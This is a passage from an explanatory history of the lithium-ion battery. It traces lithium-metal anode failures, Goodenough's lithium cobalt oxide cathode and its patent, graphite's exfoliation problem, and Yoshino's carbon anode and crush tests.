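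Less than two days later, the province announced a sale to a group of Japanese companies for $5 million. Investors had put in $120 million according to Jarratt, or about $90 million according to Balakrishnan. Haering blamed the province and believed that it had arranged the sale before it called in the loan. He may be right about the sale, but more time to repay the loan would not have made the anode safe. Under its new owners, the company switched to lithium-ion cells during the 1990s, and its successor still sells them as Molicels.

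Asia Business Daily reports that the fire also made researchers at Asahi Kasei, in Japan, more cautious. The company had already crush-tested its own carbon-anode cells.

### Other cathodes, the same anode

Exxon and Moli both used metal disulfide cathodes, so their failures alone did not establish whether the anode or the cathode was at fault. Other companies tried different cathodes. Cells with a vanadium oxide, V₃O₈, left the market for safety reasons. The Israeli company Tadiran paired lithium with manganese oxide in a 3 V cell that stored about 50 Wh/kg. If the cell overheated, its electrolyte turned into a solid polymer and stopped the current. This dealt with the consequences of a short circuit, but the anode still had to be charged slowly, over several hours. The cell failed commercially.

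Sanyo successfully paired manganese oxide with metallic lithium in disposable batteries, but a similar pair of materials failed in a rechargeable one. The problem was the repeated plating of lithium during recharging, whatever the cathode.

Reddy and colleagues list nine rechargeable lithium systems that companies commercialised before 1991. All nine had anodes of lithium metal or a lithium alloy, while their cathodes ranged from sulfides and oxides to conducting plastics and sulfur dioxide. Some had other weaknesses (Toshiba's vanadium oxide cell stored only 10 Wh/kg), so the anode may not explain every failure. But rechargeable lithium-metal batteries did not become a mass-market product with any of the nine cathodes.

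### Lithium metal since 1991

Sony's 1991 battery avoided the problem rather than solving it. Charging its carbon anode does not normally plate any metal, and Li and colleagues likewise write that lithium-ion cells "circumvented" the safety issues of lithium metal. Charging a lithium-ion cell too fast can still plate lithium on the carbon and form dendrites. The electrolyte was also still flammable, so a crush, an overcharge or a manufacturing fault could still cause thermal runaway.

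Researchers still want to use lithium metal because it would store more energy. With a modern nickel-rich cathode, a cell with a lithium metal anode could theoretically hold 454 Wh/kg, about 45% more than the 314 Wh/kg possible with graphite, according to AZoM's *Unlocking the Microscopic Origins of Dendrite Formation in Solid-State Batteries* (2026). Laboratory cells have stored more, but they wear out quickly. Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International reports that one cell at 550.7 Wh/kg fell to 80% of its capacity after 180 cycles, and another at 602.5 Wh/kg lasted only 60 cycles.

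The leading approach replaces the liquid electrolyte with a solid one that should block dendrites. Scientific American's *Solid-state batteries have reached a make-or-break moment* reports that two American companies had working cells by September 2026. QuantumScape makes a cell with a ceramic electrolyte on a pilot line and claims up to 301 Wh/kg. The cell leaves the factory without anode metal, which forms during the first charge, much as in the discharged-state cell of Whittingham's patent. Factorial uses a polymer electrolyte and claims 391 Wh/kg. Mercedes drove a car with Factorial's cells about 1,205 km without stopping, and Stellantis began road tests in June 2026.

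Dendrites remain a problem. Lithium is soft, but it can penetrate hard ceramic and crack it. When lithium leaves the anode during discharge, it leaves tiny gaps, which concentrate the current at the remaining points of contact. Pressing the layers together closes the gaps, but too much pressure can crack the ceramic or squeeze lithium through it. A 2026 survey, *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries*, still describes uncontrolled dendrite growth as a critical safety challenge for lithium metal.

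Manufacturing is a further obstacle. A pilot line makes about 1,000 cells a day and a car battery factory would need to make 100,000 or more, so defects too rare to notice on the pilot line become regular failures. Halle Cheeseman, a battery scientist and former manager at the American energy research agency ARPA-E, told Scientific American that early solid-state cells cost two to three times as much as cells with liquid electrolyte. His best guess is that solid-state cells will reach mainstream electric cars by the early 2030s.

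The largest battery maker, China's CATL, is cautious too. *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* (Popa, 2026) reports that China's government wants the first large-scale use of all-solid-state batteries by 2030, but that in June 2026 CATL's chairman, Robin Zeng, rated the technology four on a scale where nine means ready for vehicle production. Zeng thought it very unlikely that a million cars would have such batteries before 2030. Not every solid-state battery has a lithium metal anode, so cars could get solid electrolytes before lithium metal anodes. Lithium-ion cells with silicon anodes can already reach 400 Wh/kg in demanding uses such as drones, slightly more than either American company claims for lithium metal.

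## What did the cobalt oxide cathode make possible?

Replacing lithium metal with carbon makes a cell safer but lowers its voltage, and the voltage of a titanium disulfide cell was already low. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the petroleum coke that Yoshino chose for his anode sits about 0.5 V above lithium metal. A titanium disulfide cathode gives about 2.2 V against lithium metal, so it would give only about 1.7 V against coke, 23% less. Nickel-cadmium cells gave 1.2 V, and their water-based electrolyte could not catch fire.

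Goodenough says in his Nobel lecture, *The Pathway to Discovering Practical Cathode Materials for the Rechargeable Li+-ion Battery* (2019), that he realised a sulfide battery with a safer anode could not compete with nickel–metal hydride, a water-based battery. That comparison must be partly hindsight, since those batteries went on sale only in 1989. But nickel-cadmium batteries, which were already in use in the 1970s, have about the same voltage, so the argument holds equally well if they are used for the comparison.

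Goodenough had spent more than twenty years at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where he studied magnetic oxides for computer memory. He moved to Oxford in 1976 to run its Inorganic Chemistry Laboratory. Eisler (2016), in *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*, writes that Goodenough did not intend to design a complete battery and put power ahead of safety, cost and durability. So he worked on the cathode and left the anode to others.

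### Why an oxide gives a higher voltage

An electron that reaches the cathode drops into an empty energy level on a metal atom. The cell gains one volt for each electronvolt that this level lies below lithium's. A chemist can lower the level by choosing a different metal, but in a sulfide the sulfur limits how low it can go. The sulfur's own electrons fill a band of energy levels, and if the metal's empty level lay below the top of that band, the metal would take electrons from the sulfur instead of from the circuit. Eisler puts the limit for a layered sulfide against lithium metal at not much more than 2.5 V.

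Oxygen holds its electrons more tightly than sulfur does, so its band lies lower in energy. According to the American Ceramic Society's *Developing a Nobel technology*, Goodenough already knew this from his work on oxides. In an oxide, a metal such as cobalt can reach a charge of +4, which opens up an energy level about 4 electronvolts below lithium's.

The same argument can be put in terms of the free energy released when lithium enters the cathode. The cell's voltage E is

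E = −ΔG ÷ F

where ΔG is the change in free energy per mole of lithium and F is Faraday's constant. At 2.2 V, titanium disulfide releases 212 kJ per mole. A 4 V cathode has to release 386 kJ. Goodenough expected a larger release from oxides because oxygen atoms are small and attract electrons strongly.

### Starting with a full crystal

Whittingham had put lithium into an empty crystal, but the oxides that interested Goodenough do not form empty layers. The negative charge on their oxygen ions makes neighbouring sheets repel each other, and this repulsion overcomes the weak attraction that holds a sulfide's sheets together. Lithium ions between the sheets stabilise the structure, so the Oxford group started with a full crystal and took lithium out.

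Two members of the group remember the origin of this idea differently. Goodenough says that a 1978 undergraduate thesis reminded him of lithium nickel oxides he had studied in the 1950s, and that he then decided to find out how much lithium could leave such a crystal. Phil Wiseman, his research assistant, writes in Periodic Magazine, the magazine of Oxford's chemistry department, that he raised the question at Goodenough's blackboard. He wondered how many lithium "props" could come out before the oxide "roof" caved in. Both accounts could be true, since the group discussed its ideas together.

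The starting materials were already known. Chemists had described lithium nickel oxide by 1954, and a group in Bordeaux had made a sodium cobalt oxide with up to a tenth of its sodium missing. They made it in a furnace, and crystals with much less sodium or lithium are unstable at furnace temperatures. Charging a battery removes the ions at room temperature, which avoids the problem. Wiseman thinks the Bordeaux chemists were one step from the discovery.

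Chemists had mainly lacked the idea of using a battery to remove lithium from the crystal. The patent application for the new cathode dates from April 1979, only three years after Whittingham published his battery, so researchers found this component quickly once they had a reason to look for it.

### The 1980 experiment

Goodenough chose to study chromium, cobalt and nickel, and gave the experiments to Koichi Mizushima, a physicist who had just arrived from the University of Tokyo. Mizushima, Philip Jones, Wiseman and Goodenough published the results in the *Materials Research Bulletin* in 1980. The American patent, *Electrochemical Cell with New Fast Ion Conductors* (Goodenough and Mizuchima, 1981), gives the details and misspells Mizushima's name.

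The group made lithium cobalt oxide by heating pellets of lithium carbonate and cobalt carbonate in air at 900 °C for 20 hours and then firing them twice more. Chemical analysis gave a composition of Li₀.₉₉Co₁.₀₁O₂, very close to the ideal LiCoO₂. The test cell had this oxide as its cathode, lithium metal as its anode and an electrolyte of lithium tetrafluoroborate in propylene carbonate. Charging the cell removed lithium from the oxide:

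LiCoO₂ → Li₁₋ₓCoO₂ + x Li⁺ + x e⁻

The cobalt oxide cell's voltage was around 4 V, nearly twice that of titanium disulfide in similar tests. The electrolyte might have been breaking down at this voltage and distorting the readings. To rule this out, the group replaced the lithium metal with a vanadium oxide electrode, which lowered the cell's voltage, and got the same results. This second cell had no metallic lithium in either electrode, but its voltage was too low to be useful.

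X-ray measurements showed that the crystal kept its layers. After half the lithium had left, the crystal's repeating unit was about 2.4% taller, up from 14.08 to 14.42 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 0.3% narrower. The oxygen sheets moved apart slightly because fewer lithium ions remained to hold them together.

The group measured a diffusion coefficient of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm²/s for lithium in the oxide. At that rate, an ion would take about 200 seconds to cross a grain 10 micrometres wide. In titanium disulfide, the crossing would take 100 seconds according to the patent, or ten seconds according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' estimate. Lithium moved more slowly in the oxide but still fast enough for a practical battery, especially with smaller grains.

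The oxide also worked well at currents of up to 4 mA/cm², and the group could reversibly remove up to about half of its lithium. The patent gives no cycle count, so the experiment established the voltage and reversibility but not how long a battery would last.

Nickel gave about the same voltage as cobalt, but its oxide was harder to make. The group's sample was Li₀.₈₅Ni₁.₁₅O₂, and some of the extra nickel sat in the lithium layers, where it obstructed the ions. Driving a current through the cell therefore took much more extra voltage than with cobalt. Cobalt became the first choice, despite being more expensive, because it and lithium separate into almost perfect layers.

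### Half the lithium, and a supply of oxygen

The patent gives a theoretical energy of 1.11 kWh/kg for the cobalt oxide cell and 0.48 kWh/kg for titanium disulfide. The higher figure depends on almost all the lithium being able to move in and out. The Oxford group extracted about 93% of it, but Wiseman writes in his Periodic Magazine article that the cathode degraded over repeated cycles if more than half was removed. Practical cells still use only 50–60% of the lithium, according to Whittingham.

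The limit comes from the same oxygen band that allows the high voltage. As lithium leaves, more of the cobalt goes from +3 to +4. The cobalt level lies so close to the top of the oxygen band that the oxygen begins to lose electrons too, and the crystal can then give off oxygen gas.

A charged cathode also releases oxygen when heated. Research slides from Sandia National Laboratories show that layered oxides change structure as they heat up and produce oxygen that helps the solvent burn. A sealed cell contains little air, so this oxygen can make a fire much worse. *Building a better battery* lists oxygen from the cathode among the causes of battery fires in cars, aircraft and hoverboards. Titanium disulfide, the earlier cathode material, contains no oxygen, so cobalt oxide was more dangerous in this respect.

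The Oxford group had a fire of its own while trying to make the battery larger, and someone called the fire brigade. In *Celebrating a better battery*, Wiseman told Cath Harris that he had always thought cobalt oxide would be too reactive. Manufacturers could not eliminate the danger, but they could reduce it by stopping the charge while about half the lithium was still in the cathode.

### What the extra voltage was worth

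Cobalt oxide can release only about half its lithium in practice, so in a cell with a lithium metal anode it stored only slightly more energy per kilogram than titanium disulfide. One mole of LiCoO₂ weighs 97.9 g, so extracting all the lithium would give 274 mAh/g, but the practical figure is about 140. LiTiS₂ can release all its lithium, for 225 mAh/g. Multiplying these capacities by the cell voltages gives 560 Wh/kg for the cobalt oxide and 495 Wh/kg for the sulfide, a difference of 13%.

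The advantage is much larger with a carbon anode, because cobalt oxide stores its energy as less charge at a higher voltage. With carbon, the cell delivers each unit of charge at 0.5 V less and needs some carbon to hold it, so a cathode that delivers less charge loses less energy and needs less carbon.

| | LiTiS₂ cathode | LiCoO₂ cathode |
|---|---|---|
| Usable charge | 225 mAh/g | 140 mAh/g |
| Voltage against lithium metal | 2.2 V | 4.0 V |
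| Voltage against coke | 1.7 V | 3.5 V |
| Share of voltage lost | 23% | 12.5% |
| Voltage relative to nickel-cadmium | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Theoretical energy with carbon, counting both electrodes | about 240 Wh/kg | about 355 Wh/kg |

The last row assumes that the carbon holds as much lithium as graphite, 372 mAh/g. Coke holds less. If it held half as much, the figures would fall to about 175 Wh/kg for the sulfide cell and 280 for the cobalt oxide cell. Nickel-cadmium's theoretical figure is about 200, so the sulfide cell would be at best slightly better than nickel-cadmium and possibly worse, while the cobalt oxide cell would still be clearly better.

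This calculation supports Goodenough's judgement that a sulfide battery with a safe anode would not be competitive. Sony may have disagreed. In *John B. Goodenough*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, Goodenough writes that the company had been planning to combine titanium disulfide with lithium-filled graphite, though he gives no source or date.

The Oxford group saw that the high voltage allowed a different anode. According to Wiseman, the 1980 paper suggested an insertion compound for the negative electrode. The patent claims a specific example with a cobalt oxide cathode and an anode of LiTiS₂, Whittingham's old cathode material. Such a cell would contain no metallic lithium, but its voltage would be only about 1.8 V, the difference between 4.0 and 2.2. To keep most of the 4 V, the battery still needed an anode that could hold lithium at close to the metal's potential.

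### Where the lithium comes from

Cobalt oxide also let manufacturers build batteries without handling lithium metal. Titanium disulfide normally contains no lithium, so Exxon supplied the lithium as metal in the anode. LiCoO₂ already contains lithium when it is made, so a manufacturer can pair it with a carbon anode that contains none. The first charge then moves lithium from the cathode to the anode.

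According to the International Year of Crystallography website, cobalt oxide was the first positive electrode to supply a battery's lithium, but Whittingham's patent had already covered cells built with a lithium-containing cathode, LiTiS₂. If a carbon anode had worked, it could have taken up the lithium that his design plated as metal.

The lithium didn't have to come from the cathode either. Exxon's alloy anode got its lithium from a sheet of the metal inside the cell, and a similar method can load carbon with lithium. Using this method would have brought back the cost and risk of handling lithium metal, but the battery could have worked.

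A lithium-filled cathode was therefore very convenient for manufacturers but not essential. The high voltage was much harder to replace, because no layered sulfide could provide it. Cobalt oxide provided both the lithium and the voltage, and it was easy to make as a powder by heating two carbonates in a furnace.

### How Harwell came to own the patent

Goodenough tried to interest battery companies in England, continental Europe and the United States, but none wanted a licence. He says they could not imagine starting with a discharged battery. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, since a rechargeable battery can be charged before it leaves the factory. Eisler argues, more plausibly, that the companies had no safe anode to go with the cathode. With a lithium metal anode, a cobalt oxide battery would have grown dendrites as Exxon's did, and it would also have contained an expensive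 metal and a source of oxygen.

Oxford did not help either. According to Goodenough, the university "was not interested at that time in the intellectual property of its academics," though other accounts often say it refused to pay for a patent. Goodenough turned to the Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell, a government laboratory near Oxford, because he was already working with its scientists to obtain European funding for battery research.

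Goodenough understood that Harwell would recover its filing costs and then share any revenue with him and two colleagues. On the day of signing, he learned that Harwell's lawyers would not go ahead unless the inventors gave up all their rights, and the inventors signed. Goodenough explains that he did not know how valuable the invention would become and saw no other option. Wiseman, who walked with him to the signing, remembers him saying that nobody was going to get rich out of it.

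Harwell filed the British application on 5 April 1979. The European Patent Office's *Electrochemical cell and method of making ion conductors for said cell* followed in October 1980, and the American patent in November 1981. The patent received little attention for years. Falling oil prices reduced interest in batteries, and in 1986 Goodenough left for Texas while many other solid-state chemists moved into the new field of high-temperature superconductivity.

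The patent drew attention again when Japanese companies began to develop the battery. In 1989 its original drafter telephoned Wiseman to say that a large Japanese company was trying to have it thrown out, and Wiseman helped answer the company's arguments. Sony later challenged the patent because Wiseman had presented early results at a conference in Brussels in January 1979, three months before the British filing. A public disclosure before the filing could have made the patent invalid, but his talk had been at a private meeting, and the patent survived.

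Harwell then collected royalties from licences, including Sony's. Goodenough puts them at many millions of pounds, and Wiseman at tens of millions, though he is unsure of the figure. Eisler says billions of dollars, which seems too high, because a patent filed in 1980 had less than ten years left when Sony's battery went on sale. Goodenough received none of the money. Wiseman eventually received a consultancy fee. His total profit was £450, after spending £50 on a lithium-ion battery to see what Sony had made.

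The arrangement was unfair to the inventors, but there is little sign that it delayed the battery. Anyone could read the 1980 paper, and Yoshino used it when he needed a cathode. The cathode was ready more than a decade before Sony's product, so most of the remaining wait must have had other causes.

### Who else deserves credit?

Mizushima is listed first on the 1980 paper and is one of only two inventors on the patent. He spent a year on the measurements before he was satisfied with them. "Koichi did most of the work but has never received much recognition," Wiseman told Cath Harris. Goodenough chose the class of materials and explained why it should work. Both men therefore have a strong claim to the discovery, but only Goodenough shared the Nobel Prize.

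Wiseman drafted the paper after Mizushima had returned to Tokyo. Jones did the chemical analysis and X-ray work for his undergraduate research project. He then joined the Royal Air Force and did not know his results had been published until Wiseman traced him in 2010, shortly before the Royal Society of Chemistry put up a plaque at the laboratory. The plaque names all four, according to Himetop's *Lithium-ion battery memorial tablet*.

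Ned Godshall, at Stanford, was studying lithium cobalt oxide at about the same time. *History of the lithium-ion battery* credits him with demonstrating a 4 V cell shortly before the Oxford group. His patent with Raistrick and Huggins, *Ternary compound electrode for lithium cells*, describes a very different battery, with a molten salt electrolyte and an operating temperature of 350–500 °C. The inventors wanted a battery for electric vehicles and power stations, and they chose oxides mainly because the iron sulfide in earlier hot batteries corroded the other parts.

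In these cells, each unit of cobalt oxide took up three more lithium atoms, which broke the crystal down:

LiCoO₂ + 3 Li → Co + 2 Li₂O

The Stanford patent gives a theoretical energy of 1,110 Wh/kg against pure lithium, by coincidence the same as the Oxford patent. Faraday's law gives 677 Ah per kilogram for this reaction, so the average voltage is only about 1.6 V. The Oxford cell reached the same energy with less than one lithium per cobalt, at more than 4 V.

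A Stanford paper on the same type of cell, *Relationships among electrochemical, thermodynamic, and oxygen potential quantities*, also reports that oxides with a high oxygen pressure were unstable in the molten salt at 400 °C. A cathode's voltage rises with its oxygen pressure, so the molten-salt cell could not use the high-voltage reaction that made the Oxford cell useful. Godshall deserves credit for independently recognising that lithium cobalt oxide could work as an electrode. But without evidence that Stanford made a room-temperature cell, the Oxford group has the better claim to the 4 V intercalation cathode in Sony's battery.

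## How was a carbon anode found when graphite kept failing?

Graphite was the obvious anode to pair with the cobalt oxide cathode because it takes up lithium at almost the same potential as lithium metal, so the cell would keep nearly all of the cathode's 4 V. By 1975 chemists could fill graphite with lithium up to the composition LiC₆, either by using molten lithium or by compressing graphite with lithium powder (Asenbauer, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2020, *The success story of graphite as a lithium-ion anode material*). But when researchers in the 1970s tried to insert lithium by charging a battery, the liquid electrolyte destroyed the graphite.

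### How the solvent splits graphite apart

Graphite is a stack of flat carbon sheets 3.35 ångströms apart. As in titanium disulfide, only weak forces hold the sheets together. Lithium ions slip in at the edges and fill the stack in stages. They first spread thinly through all the gaps, then gather in every fourth gap, later in every second, and finally occupy all of them. A full gap is about 3.70 ångströms wide, roughly 10% wider than an empty one, and it shrinks back when the lithium leaves.

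In the electrolyte, though, solvent molecules surround each lithium ion, and the ion has to shed them before it enters the graphite to avoid damaging it. In propylene carbonate, the usual solvent of the time, the ion enters with solvent still attached, which chemists call co-intercalation. The solvent molecules are far larger than the ion, so they force the graphite sheets apart, and they also decompose inside the crystal. The sheets then peel away in flakes, a process called exfoliation, which soon ruins the electrode.

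Graphite's low potential adds a second problem. Electrolytes of this type begin to decompose at about 0.8 V above the potential of lithium metal, but graphite takes up lithium only below 0.25 V, so the electrolyte is already breaking down on the carbon surface when lithium starts to enter. The reaction would stop if its products sealed the surface. In propylene carbonate, however, the film they form partly dissolves, grows back and cracks, according to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, and every new flake that breaks off exposes more bare carbon. Much of the charging current therefore decomposes the electrolyte instead of storing lithium.

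A host material that worked above 0.8 V would avoid the decomposition, but it would lower the cell's 4 V by at least a fifth. To keep the voltage, researchers needed either a liquid that left graphite intact or a carbon that could withstand propylene carbonate.

### Lithium in graphite before 1985

Between 1974 and 1976, Jürgen Besenhard, a chemist at the Technical University of Munich, used an electric current to insert lithium into graphite, and he proposed using the reaction in batteries. His cells lasted very few cycles because he had no electrolyte that would keep the solvent out of the graphite.

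Samar Basu came to the problem from physics. A materials laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania was studying LiC₆ because its simple structure made it a good test of theory, and had learned to make large, pure samples in molten lithium. A colleague, Wayne Worrell, was working on layered cathodes for lithium batteries in the same building. In *Chemistry & Electrochemistry of Lithium Intercalated Carbon*, Basu credits combining the two projects with establishing LiC₆ as an anode. He adds that the US government agencies that paid for most of the work had not foreseen this use.

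Basu then moved to Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. His first patent there, *Rechargeable battery*, describes a graphite anode in molten chloride salts at about 375 °C. At a current of 6 mA/cm², the anode's potential differed from that of pure lithium by only about 0.002 volts. Molten salt contains no solvent molecules that could enter the graphite, so the anode could be recharged many times. But the battery ran at 375 to 500 °C, which is too hot for use in a telephone.

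Basu's next patent, *Ambient temperature rechargeable battery* (1983), made the anode work at room temperature. It describes soaking graphite rods in lithium at 350 °C for 18 to 24 hours, crushing the resulting LiC₆ and pressing it into a pellet. The cathode was niobium triselenide, and the electrolyte was a lithium salt in dioxolane, a solvent that Exxon had also used and that, unlike most, did not react with LiC₆. *Early studies on anodic properties of lithium intercalated graphite* (1999) gives the cell's voltage as 2.77 V and describes its reversibility as excellent. The cell deserves more attention than it usually gets, because *History of the lithium-ion battery* and other accounts tend to stress how graphite failed in liquid electrolytes until about 1990.

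Basu still had to load the graphite with lithium in advance, in a box filled with purified argon, and the patent gives no cycle count. The cell's voltage was only 2.77 V, so it could not show whether dioxolane would withstand a 4 V cathode.

In France, Rachid Yazami and Philippe Touzain replaced the liquid electrolyte with a solid polymer, which has no small molecules to slip between the graphite sheets. Asenbauer and colleagues call their 1983 result the first successful attempt to put lithium reversibly into graphite in an electrochemical cell. *History of the lithium-ion battery* instead credits the first carbon anode to Bell Laboratories' 1981 patent. Basu has the better claim to the first working anode, since he had also applied for his room-temperature patent in 1982. Yazami and Touzain's cell showed more clearly that the solvent was causing graphite to fail, but the polymer conducted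 ions too poorly at room temperature for a portable battery.

Sanyo also had a claim to the graphite anode. Hironosuke Ikeda of Sanyo filed a patent for one in 1980 or 1981, according to *Development of lithium ion batteries*, a background paper from the Japan Prize foundation, which honoured Yoshino in 2018. At least four laboratories therefore knew of the idea before Asahi Kasei had a carbon that worked.

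### The rocking chair

Other researchers started with the design of the whole cell. In 1978 the French electrochemist Michel Armand proposed a battery with intercalation hosts for both electrodes, so that the same ions would move back and forth between them. He called it a rocking-chair battery. M. Lazzari and Bruno Scrosati, at the University of Rome, built one in 1980, with a titanium disulfide cathode and a tungsten dioxide anode that already contained lithium. The cell was rechargeable, and neither electrode contained lithium metal.

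It was also heavy. A mole of tungsten dioxide weighs 216 g, so even with one lithium atom for every tungsten atom it stores only

26.8 Ah ÷ 216 g = 0.124 Ah/g, or about 124 mAh/g

That is a third of what graphite can hold. Oxide anodes also take up lithium at a potential well above that of lithium metal, which lowers the cell's voltage. In 1986 Auborn and Barberio, at Bell Laboratories, paired a molybdenum dioxide anode with Goodenough's cobalt oxide and got 1.8 V, less than half the voltage the same cathode gives against lithium metal. The rocking-chair design worked, but it needed a light anode with a low potential to perform much better than nickel-cadmium.

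### Yoshino's plastic anode

Akira Yoshino's work on plastics led him to carbon. In 1981, at Asahi Kasei, he began to study polyacetylene, a chain of carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. Some of the electrons in the double bonds can move along the chain, so the plastic conducts electricity. The chemist Hideki Shirakawa had made the first highly conductive samples in the 1970s.

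A voltage can pull electrons out of polyacetylene or push extra ones in. When extra electrons go in, lithium ions from the electrolyte settle beside the polymer chains to balance the charge, so the plastic can serve as an anode. Most researchers preferred to pull electrons out and use polyacetylene as a cathode, because that form was more stable in air and water and gave 4 V or more. Yoshino chose the anode because he believed that metallic lithium was keeping rechargeable lithium batteries off the market. According to Japan Prize, Alan MacDiarmid of the University of Pennsylvania had already filed a patent for a polyacetylene anode in 1980 or 1981.

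Yoshino's polyacetylene anode improved steadily, but he had no suitable cathode to pair it with. He lists fifteen cathode materials from the early 1980s, including titanium disulfide, and none contained lithium. Polyacetylene didn't either, so neither electrode could have supplied the lithium ions the cell needed. LiTiS₂ could have supplied them, but at only about half the voltage of cobalt oxide.

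Months passed without progress. On the last working day of 1982, Yoshino was tidying his office and had an afternoon to spare, so he read some papers that he had put aside. One was the Oxford group's 1980 paper on lithium cobalt oxide. He immediately wrote down the charging reaction, with PA standing for polyacetylene:

PA + LiCoO₂ → LiₓPA + Li₁₋ₓCoO₂

His team built the cell in a test tube at the beginning of 1983, and it worked. He filed a patent the same year.

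The battery depended less on Yoshino's free afternoon than the story suggests. He started on polyacetylene only in 1981, so leaving the paper unread delayed him by less than two years, and by his own account he had been stuck for only months.

Polyacetylene had two serious faults. Heat degraded it even in a sealed cell, which protected it only from oxygen, and its density was just 1.2 g/cm³. The low density meant that the new battery was much lighter than a lead-acid battery of the same capacity but not much smaller, and makers of portable devices needed a battery that was both light and small. A carbon with a density of 2.1 g/cm³ that stored the same charge per gram would take up only 57% as much space.

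### From plastic to carbon

Carbon was a natural next step after polyacetylene, because carbon sheets contain the same alternating bonds, but in two dimensions. In 1984 Yoshino's team collected carbon samples from manufacturers and tested them as anodes. None of them worked, and the research stopped.

The sample that worked came from another part of Asahi Kasei. A fibre laboratory in Nobeoka, in southern Japan, was developing a carbon fibre by passing benzene or toluene vapour through a furnace at 1,000 °C, where fibres a few micrometres thick grew on the walls. Carbon normally needs much higher temperatures to form well-ordered crystals, but the new fibre was already fairly well ordered. It took up and released lithium far better than the commercial samples. Yoshino paired it with cobalt oxide, and Asahi Kasei applied for a patent in 1985.

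The patent covers more than the fibre. Yoshino, Sanechika and Nakajima, in *Secondary battery*, define the useful carbons by their structure, whatever their source. The density ρ has to lie between 1.70 and 2.18 g/cm³, and the crystals inside the carbon have to be thicker than 10 ångströms but thinner than

120ρ − 189 ångströms

The upper limit on crystal thickness is about 73 ångströms, or some 20 sheets, for the densest carbon allowed, and 15 ångströms, or about four sheets, for the least dense. Ordinary graphite falls outside the range because it is denser and its crystals are much thicker. The inventors also set a maximum temperature of 2,400 °C for making the carbon and preferred to stay below 1,400 °C, whereas graphite producers heat their material to nearly 3,000 °C.

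In their patent, Yoshino and his colleagues call it an "unexpected discovery" that carbon with a somewhat irregular structure worked better for positive ions such as lithium. Earlier researchers had long tried to use graphite as a cathode, with negative ions such as perchlorate between its sheets. That required a carbon that formed layered compounds easily, so the most regular graphite was best, and anyone who applied the same rule to lithium would have chosen the wrong carbons.

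The inventors did not claim to be the first to propose a carbon anode. In their patent, they discussed a 1983 Japanese application that used partly charred resin fibres and a 1984 one that used graphite, and dismissed both as impractical. They also cited a paper that A. N. Dey published in 1970 as evidence that lithium-filled graphite reacts strongly with electrolytes. Their new contribution was to identify which carbons worked. One of the cells in the patent still worked at its 500th charge-discharge cycle.

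Asahi Kasei later moved from the fibre to petroleum coke, which refineries already produced in bulk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the 1985 breakthrough as the discovery that certain grades of coke were stable, whereas Yoshino attributes it to the fibre. The fibre seems to have come first, since the Academy also says that Yoshino tried polyacetylene, then the fibre and "eventually" coke.

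### Why a less perfect carbon survived

Petroleum coke contains small stacks of well-ordered sheets, like tiny graphite crystals, embedded in disordered carbon. Lithium can enter the stacks, but the surrounding carbon holds their edges in place, so solvent molecules cannot easily push the sheets apart. *History of the lithium-ion battery* adds that a disordered surface reacts less with the electrolyte.

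The Academy writes that the researchers "assumed" this protective effect, so at the time they were inferring it from coke's survival. Moli Energy, the Canadian company whose lithium metal cells NTT recalled in 1989, supplied better evidence. Fong, Al-Janby and Dahn (1991), in *Carbonaceous electrodes for lithium cells*, compare the surface area of carbons before and after they first take up lithium. They believe that highly ordered carbon can gain a lot of surface area during this step, as it would if its sheets were splitting, and that this causes much of its large initial loss of capacity. Coke does not gain surface area in this way.

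Disorder helps only up to a point, because carbon heated too little has a very large surface area, conducts electricity badly and holds little lithium. This probably explains why Yoshino's first samples failed, since carbon made for another purpose could easily be too ordered or too disordered.

Even a good coke stored less lithium than graphite, and at a higher voltage: about 0.5 V above lithium metal, whereas Basu had measured 0.03 to 0.035 V for LiC₆. The higher anode voltage reduced the cell's voltage, but the cobalt oxide cathode's voltage was high enough to make up for the loss.

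### The crush tests

Removing the metallic lithium should have made the battery safer, but Asahi Kasei did not know whether it would be safe enough to sell. Nobody had written safety rules for such a battery, so the team adapted more than ten tests from those for similar products. They considered running the tests on a riverbank near the research centre but doubted the local authority would allow it. They then found that the company's explosives division was willing to lend them its test site in the mountains.

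In the best-known test, the team dropped a steel weight on cells of both types. The cell with a lithium metal anode started to burn intensely about 20 seconds after the impact, while the new cell, with carbon and cobalt oxide, still showed no sign of danger after an hour. Yoshino (2015), in *ﾘﾁｳﾑｲｵﾝ電池 現在・過去・未来* (Lithium-Ion Batteries: Present, Past and Future), dates the tests to the summer of 1986. According to his slides, development would speed up if the cell passed and stop if it failed.

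The lithium cell was disposable, so the test did not measure the added danger of dead lithium in a recharged cell. The test was also much too small to show how often a mass-produced cell would catch fire. But it showed that a carbon cell could be crushed without burning, which was enough for the company to continue.

In a talk reported by the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, Yoshino said he was not sure lithium-ion batteries would ever have gone into mass production if the tests had failed. That is probably too strong. If the cell had burned because of some detail of Asahi Kasei's design, one of the other companies at work could have corrected it. Moli's carbon patent lists fifteen Japanese applications published in 1988 alone. A failure caused by the carbon and cobalt oxide themselves would have been much more damaging, because every company using the same materials would have run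 into it.

Japan Prize divides the credit in a similar way. It credits Goodenough with the cathode and MacDiarmid, Ikeda and others with the idea of the anode, and says Yoshino's greatest achievement was proving that the whole system worked. It also credits Yoshino with a thin polyethylene separator, whose pores melt shut and stop the flow of ions if the cell overheats, and with the aluminium foil that carries current to and from the cathode.

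### How graphite came back

Moli was still selling lithium metal cells when it applied for its carbon patent on 11 May 1989, three months before the NTT phone caught fire. The patent lists the dangers of those cells, including dendrites and molten lithium that could react with the cathode and burst the can. Moli's scientists therefore understood the problem and had a possible solution before the recall, but customers already had the cells in their phones.

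The same patent describes two ways to make ordered carbon usable. One was to embed graphite-like regions in less ordered carbon, much as in coke, and the other was to warm the cell to between 55 and 70 °C while lithium first entered the carbon. Both reduced the initial loss, but changing the solvent worked better.

In July 1990, Fong, von Sacken and Dahn reported that change in *Studies of lithium intercalation into carbons using nonaqueous electrochemical cells*. All three worked at Moli and had submitted the paper in October 1989. They tested graphite and petroleum coke against lithium metal, in an electrolyte whose solvent was half propylene carbonate and half ethylene carbonate. Some electrolyte decomposed when lithium first entered the carbon, but the decomposition then stopped, and the cells lost no capacity in later cycles.

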